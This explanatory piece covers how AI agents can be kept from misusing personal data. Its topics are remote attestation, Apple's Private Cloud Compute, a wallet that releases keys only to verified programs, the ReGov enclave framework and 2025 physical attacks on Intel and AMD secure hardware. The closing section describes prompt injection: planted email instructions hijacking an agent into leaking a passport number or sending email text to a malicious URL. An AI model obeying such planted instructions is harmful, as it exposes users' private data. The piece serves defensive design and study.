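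Some labels are easy to produce. Costa and colleagues suggest treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and note that mail servers can verify sender addresses. A signed credential shows who issued it. But an email's recipients may not be the right readers for every fact in it, and much of what people keep in a wallet has no reliable source.

The wallet would also need to release data only to software that honours the labels, because an ordinary agent would put the passport number into its model's context and ignore the label. The wallet would therefore need proof that it is dealing with the expected software, which is the purpose of attestation in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Even with CaMeL, every tool has to label what it returns, and the planner needs an exact description of each tool's results because it writes its program before seeing them.

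Once the agent sends the passport number to an airline, the label has no effect unless the airline runs compatible software. The wallet can still control whether the number is sent, provided the agent can't add readers to the label itself, as with AgentCrypt's tags.

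## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: releasing data only to verified software

When an agent requests a passport number from a wallet, its access token identifies the agent. The token doesn't show whether the agent's software will follow the label on the number, or whether the company running it has added code that logs every passport number. Attestation can provide this missing information through signed evidence from hardware about which software is running on it. Apple has relied on it since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac.

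### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Normally, whoever administers a computer can read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment is a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the administrator. Intel's SGX protects an enclave, which is part of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA offers similar protection for the graphics processors that run AI models.

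Attestation lets a remote party check what is running in such an environment. The hardware calculates a hash of the software, called a measurement, when the software loads. The chip signs the measurement with a private key that it is designed never to release, and a certificate from the manufacturer authenticates the matching public key.

Suppose the chip has the toy RSA key from earlier, with 33 and 3 as the public key and 7 as the private key. The approved agent program has the hash 5, which the chip signs as 14. The wallet checks the signature and finds 5 on its list of approved programs. If the company adds the line that logs passport numbers, the hash might become 8. The chip will sign that as 2, which is a valid signature because 2³ = 8. But 8 isn't on the wallet's list, so the wallet refuses the request.

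The signed statement should also contain a public key that the program has just created inside the protected environment. Otherwise, the company could show the wallet a genuine statement and substitute its own key. Including a fresh random number from the wallet prevents the company from reusing an old statement, perhaps from a machine that someone has since broken into.

### One request to Private Cloud Compute

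End-to-end encryption keeps a messaging company from reading its customers' messages, but an AI model has to read a request to answer it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a different arrangement, in which the phone encrypts the request to particular servers after checking their software. If Nora asks her iPhone to summarise a long email thread about her mother's illness, and the phone needs a larger model, the request goes like this:

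1. The phone puts together the text, the name of the model it wants and some settings.
2. A load balancer, which distributes work among the servers, offers the phone a small selection of them. It doesn't know whose phone is asking.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and measurements. It rejects any server whose software doesn't match a release in a public log.
4. The phone encrypts the request with a fresh key, then encrypts that key for the servers that passed.
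5. An outside company relays the request, so Apple doesn't learn the phone's internet address.
6. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes Nora's data.

Apple reinforces the deletion in several ways. Each time a server restarts, it generates new random encryption keys for its data storage and keeps no copy of the old ones, so anything left there becomes unreadable. The servers have no remote login for staff and no general-purpose log. The only log records that can leave a server are types Apple has specified and audited in advance.

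Apple also assumes that a skilled attacker might compromise a single server. If there were 1,000 servers and each phone encrypted its request for 10 of them, the compromised server could decrypt about 1% of requests. The attacker couldn't direct Nora's request to that server, because the load balancer can't tell which request is hers.

Despite this anonymity, Apple has to keep strangers from using its servers, so each request carries a single-use ticket with a blind signature, which Apple makes without seeing the ticket. In the toy version, the phone's ticket is the number 13. The phone picks a random number, 2, multiplies 13 by 2³ to get 104, and sends Apple the remainder after division by 33, which is 5. Apple signs the 5 and returns 14. The phone divides 14 by 2 to get 7, which is a valid signature on its ticket because 7³ = 343 leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 33. When the ticket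 comes back with a request, Apple can check the signature but can't connect the 13 to the 5 it signed.

### What changed in 2026

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for its most demanding tasks, including agents that use tools. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors protected by TDX, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's devices still send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent companies. The first version had only some of these protections, and Apple planned to phase in the rest over the summer.

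An update to Apple's security guide on 7 July describes more of what runs on the servers. ConductAtlas' *Change record CA-C-003520* (2026) classes it as a change to the documentation, not to the system. The new contents list, which ConductAtlas reproduces, includes an agent that coordinates tools across several servers. In this case the phone doesn't check every server itself, because servers can check one another on its behalf. Another agent handles longer conversations and keeps a limited amount of data from one request to the next, so Apple's original promise to retain nothing after each response apparently doesn't fully apply to it.

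The approved software has also had at least one serious flaw. In May, Apple published a record (MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685*, 2026) of a bug that could leak sensitive information to an attacker with a privileged position on the network, and listed release 5E290.3 as the fix. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that its researcher found the bug with Apple's public research tools and received $150,000. Publishing the software helped expose the bug, but until Apple fixed it, a phone would have accepted a server running the flawed release because it was genuine Apple software.

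### A wallet that releases keys to a program

Nora's wallet could treat an AI agent much as her phone treats a PCC server. Suppose the wallet stores an encrypted scan of her passport, and an AI company runs her agent in a trusted execution environment.

1. The agent program starts, creates a pair of keys and asks for the scan.
2. The wallet sends a random number. The chip signs a statement with that number, the program's hash and its new public key.
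3. The wallet checks the signature and looks for the hash on its list of approved programs.
4. If everything matches, the wallet encrypts the scan's key with the program's public key, and only that program can decrypt it.

The travel key in attribute-based encryption works in any program that gets a copy of it. Here the wallet releases the key only to a program it recognises, and that program can keep the key from the company running the program. The wallet could require an agent with AgentCrypt's wrapper or CaMeL's interpreter, and the hash would prove that nobody had removed the checks.

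This ties the use of the data to the code. If the approved program has no function for saving passport numbers, the company's administrators can't switch one on later. If they change the program, its next request will fail. A contract might also forbid saving them, but Nora would have to find out that the company had broken it.

Settings can undermine this if the measurement doesn't cover them. For example, if the program reads the address for its error reports from an unmeasured settings file, the company could redirect the reports, with Nora's data in them, without changing the hash. The measurement has to cover every setting that affects where data goes, or the program has to reject dangerous values. PCC also has settings that Apple can change while a server is running, so a reviewer needs to examine both the code and what those settings can do.

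The measurement should also cover the model, as it does in PCC, where model files get the same protection against tampering as the code. If an approved program sends Nora's passport to a model on another company's unverified server, the attestation covers only the program, not the model or the server.

### Who approves an update

Every update changes the program's hash, even if it only fixes a security flaw, so somebody has to add the new hash to the wallet's list. Nora could approve each new hash herself, but she has no way to judge from it whether the program is safe.

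In PCC, Apple decides which software can receive users' data. The public log makes it harder for Apple to abuse that power, because a special version made to spy on one customer would have to appear in the log, and Apple couldn't remove it later without detection. But a logged release hasn't necessarily been inspected by anyone outside Apple. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if an update becomes available. A bad release could therefore handle requests for up to three months before outside researchers could examine it.

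The hardware evidence also depends on Apple. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, objects that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple has commissioned an independent audit of its controls over the system that prepares servers for use, which helps because a phone can't inspect the hardware. In Google's data centres, Apple couldn't fake all the hardware evidence by itself, but it alone still controls which software its devices trust.

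A stricter wallet could require two signatures on each update, one from the agent's developer and one from an independent reviewer. But if the review took two weeks, Nora would have to either use an agent with a known flaw or go without an agent during that time. A sensible compromise would let either party withdraw an old version immediately but require both to approve a new one.

These decisions matter more when the software keeps data. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google wants to add stored memory to its private AI cloud. If a server deletes everything, a bad update can expose only the requests that arrive after it. But a service with memory has to give each new version access to the old memories, so one bad approval could expose years of them.

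### ReGov: enforcing limits on the recipient's device

A Solid pod has no control over a file once the recipient has a copy. *ReGov*, a framework that *Blockchain based resource governance for decentralized web environments* (2023) introduces, tries to solve this with trusted hardware on the recipient's device. The example is a diver, Bob, who has photographed a recently discovered species of whale, and a marine biologist, Alice, who wants to study the picture. Bob sets four rules:

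- Only scientific apps may open the photo.
- Alice may use it only in Europe.
- Her device must delete it after 100 openings.
- Her device must delete it after 20 days.

When Alice requests the photo, Bob's data store, modelled on a Solid pod, first uses attestation to check that the request came from an approved SGX enclave. It then verifies Alice's signature and her subscription to the data market. The photo and its rules go into encrypted storage that only the enclave can open. Each time an app requests the photo, the enclave checks Alice's location, the type of app and how many more times she can open it. If she tries to post the photo with a social media app, the enclave denies the app access.

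A blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can secretly change, holds Bob's rules and the photo's web address. Bob can use the blockchain to request the enclave's log of how Alice has used the photo. If the blockchain is public, everyone else can also read the rules and the address. That might be acceptable for a photo of a whale, but an entry for a letter from a cancer clinic would reveal something even if nobody could open the letter.

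The prototype also relies on software outside the enclave more than its purpose allows. The enclave gets the device's location from that software, so Alice could probably supply a false one. The same software has to trigger the enclave's search for expired files, so she could delay their deletion by stopping it. After a successful check, the app receives the photo in readable form, and the enclave can't control what the app does with it. ReGov relies on a list of approved apps that block screenshots, but the paper acknowledges that Alice could still photograph her screen with another camera.

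The evaluation is fairly limited. The researchers checked their design against eight requirements derived from the whale example and concluded it met them all. They didn't attack the prototype or test it with users. They measured the fees for using the blockchain on a local test network, in units called gas. The dollar figures below assume a price of 0.004 cents per unit.

| Action | Gas | Cost at that price |
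|---|---|---|
| Set up the market's index, once | 3,255,000 | $130 |
| Register a data store | 2,082,494 | $83 |
| Register one file | 143,004 | $5.72 |
| Limit how often a recipient may open it | 138,768 | $5.55 |
| Start a check on how recipients used it | 42,000 | $1.68 |

The researchers found that prices differ by four orders of magnitude, so an $83 registration could cost about one cent elsewhere. At the higher price, registering 1,000 emails would cost $5,720, which is too expensive for an ordinary mailbox. Bob could set one default rule for his whole data store, but he would still pay to register each file.

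### Physical attacks on Intel and AMD hardware

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the hardware that ReGov and many cloud services rely on. All three require physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Hardware protection | Access required | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Limited physical access to the motherboard | The attacker can bypass the protection; with SGX, they can read and change protected memory |
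| WireTap | Intel SGX | Physical access to the memory hardware | The attacker can read protected data and obtain attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access and control of the operating system's core | The attacker can extract secret keys, including some attestation keys |

The equipment for these attacks is cheap. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the Battering RAM attack, puts its hardware cost at less than €50. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail device costs under $1,000 and that the researchers obtained attestation keys even from fully updated machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires compromising the operating system, but the attack itself takes only three minutes.

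Stolen attestation keys are especially damaging because the thief can lie about any program. In the toy example, someone who has the chip's private key, 7, can run the passport-logging program, whose hash is 8, and sign a statement that its hash is 5. The wallet would then hand over the key to the passport scan. TEE.fail also showed that stolen keys could be used to defeat NVIDIA's attestation and run AI software without the protection it was supposed to have.

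Intel pointed out that the first two attacks assume an adversary with direct access to the hardware. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD didn't seem concerned about Battering RAM for that reason, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix for TEE.fail. Their position is reasonable if the hardware only has to stop remote intruders, but customers also buy these protections to keep the cloud company from reading their data, and its staff have physical access to the servers.

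The attacks don't apply directly to PCC servers, which use Apple's own chips, because the researchers targeted Intel and AMD hardware. Apple also encrypts the memory of the Secure Enclave, the part of its chips that protects the keys, and defends that memory against attackers who try to restore old data. However, the AI model runs outside the Secure Enclave, and Apple recognises that an attacker might extract data from a server while it is processing a request. Apple's defences include detailed images of each server's components, a tamper switch and an outside observer who monitors the checks when servers arrive at the data centre.

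The Google servers are more exposed because they use Intel TDX and NVIDIA hardware, both of which TEE.fail affects. By design, a stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough to add a fake server, because Apple also requires evidence from a second company and keeps a record of approved hardware. These checks wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker from reading a genuine server's memory. But the attacker would need to get into a Google data centre and compromise the server's software, and still couldn't direct Nora's requests to that server.

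ReGov's protection is much weaker because the recipient owns the machine. Alice, whom Bob's rules are supposed to restrict, has full physical access to it. If her processor is vulnerable, inexpensive equipment could let her keep the photo forever. A company that wants to keep customers' driving licences could do the same, with more money and expertise.

### A verified agent can still be hijacked

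Attestation proves which program and model are running, but not that the model will resist manipulation, because the agent's hash doesn't change when the agent reads an email with planted instructions.

Deleting data after each request doesn't prevent a leak either. A hijacked agent could send Nora's passport number through an email tool before the server deletes its own copy as promised.

Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, calls preventing prompt injection "an active research area". It distinguishes attackers who change the details of an action, such as the recipient of a message meant for the user's mother, from those who change the action itself. In the second case, a user might ask for a summary of an email and the agent might instead open a malicious web page with the email's text in the URL.

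Apple recommends starting with protections that ordinary code enforces. An app can remove sensitive data before the model sees it, or hold every tool call until a check succeeds. Siri's software similarly assesses the risk of an action, based on what the action can do and the current situation, and asks the user to confirm if the risk is high.

Attestation can make the checks in code more useful, because a wallet can withhold data from an agent that doesn't have them. For example, Nora's wallet might approve only a program that can contact no one but her airline and has no setting for the company to add another address. A hijacked agent could not then email her passport number to a stranger, but it might still enter the number in a booking that the attacker had made with the same airline and could look up afterwards.
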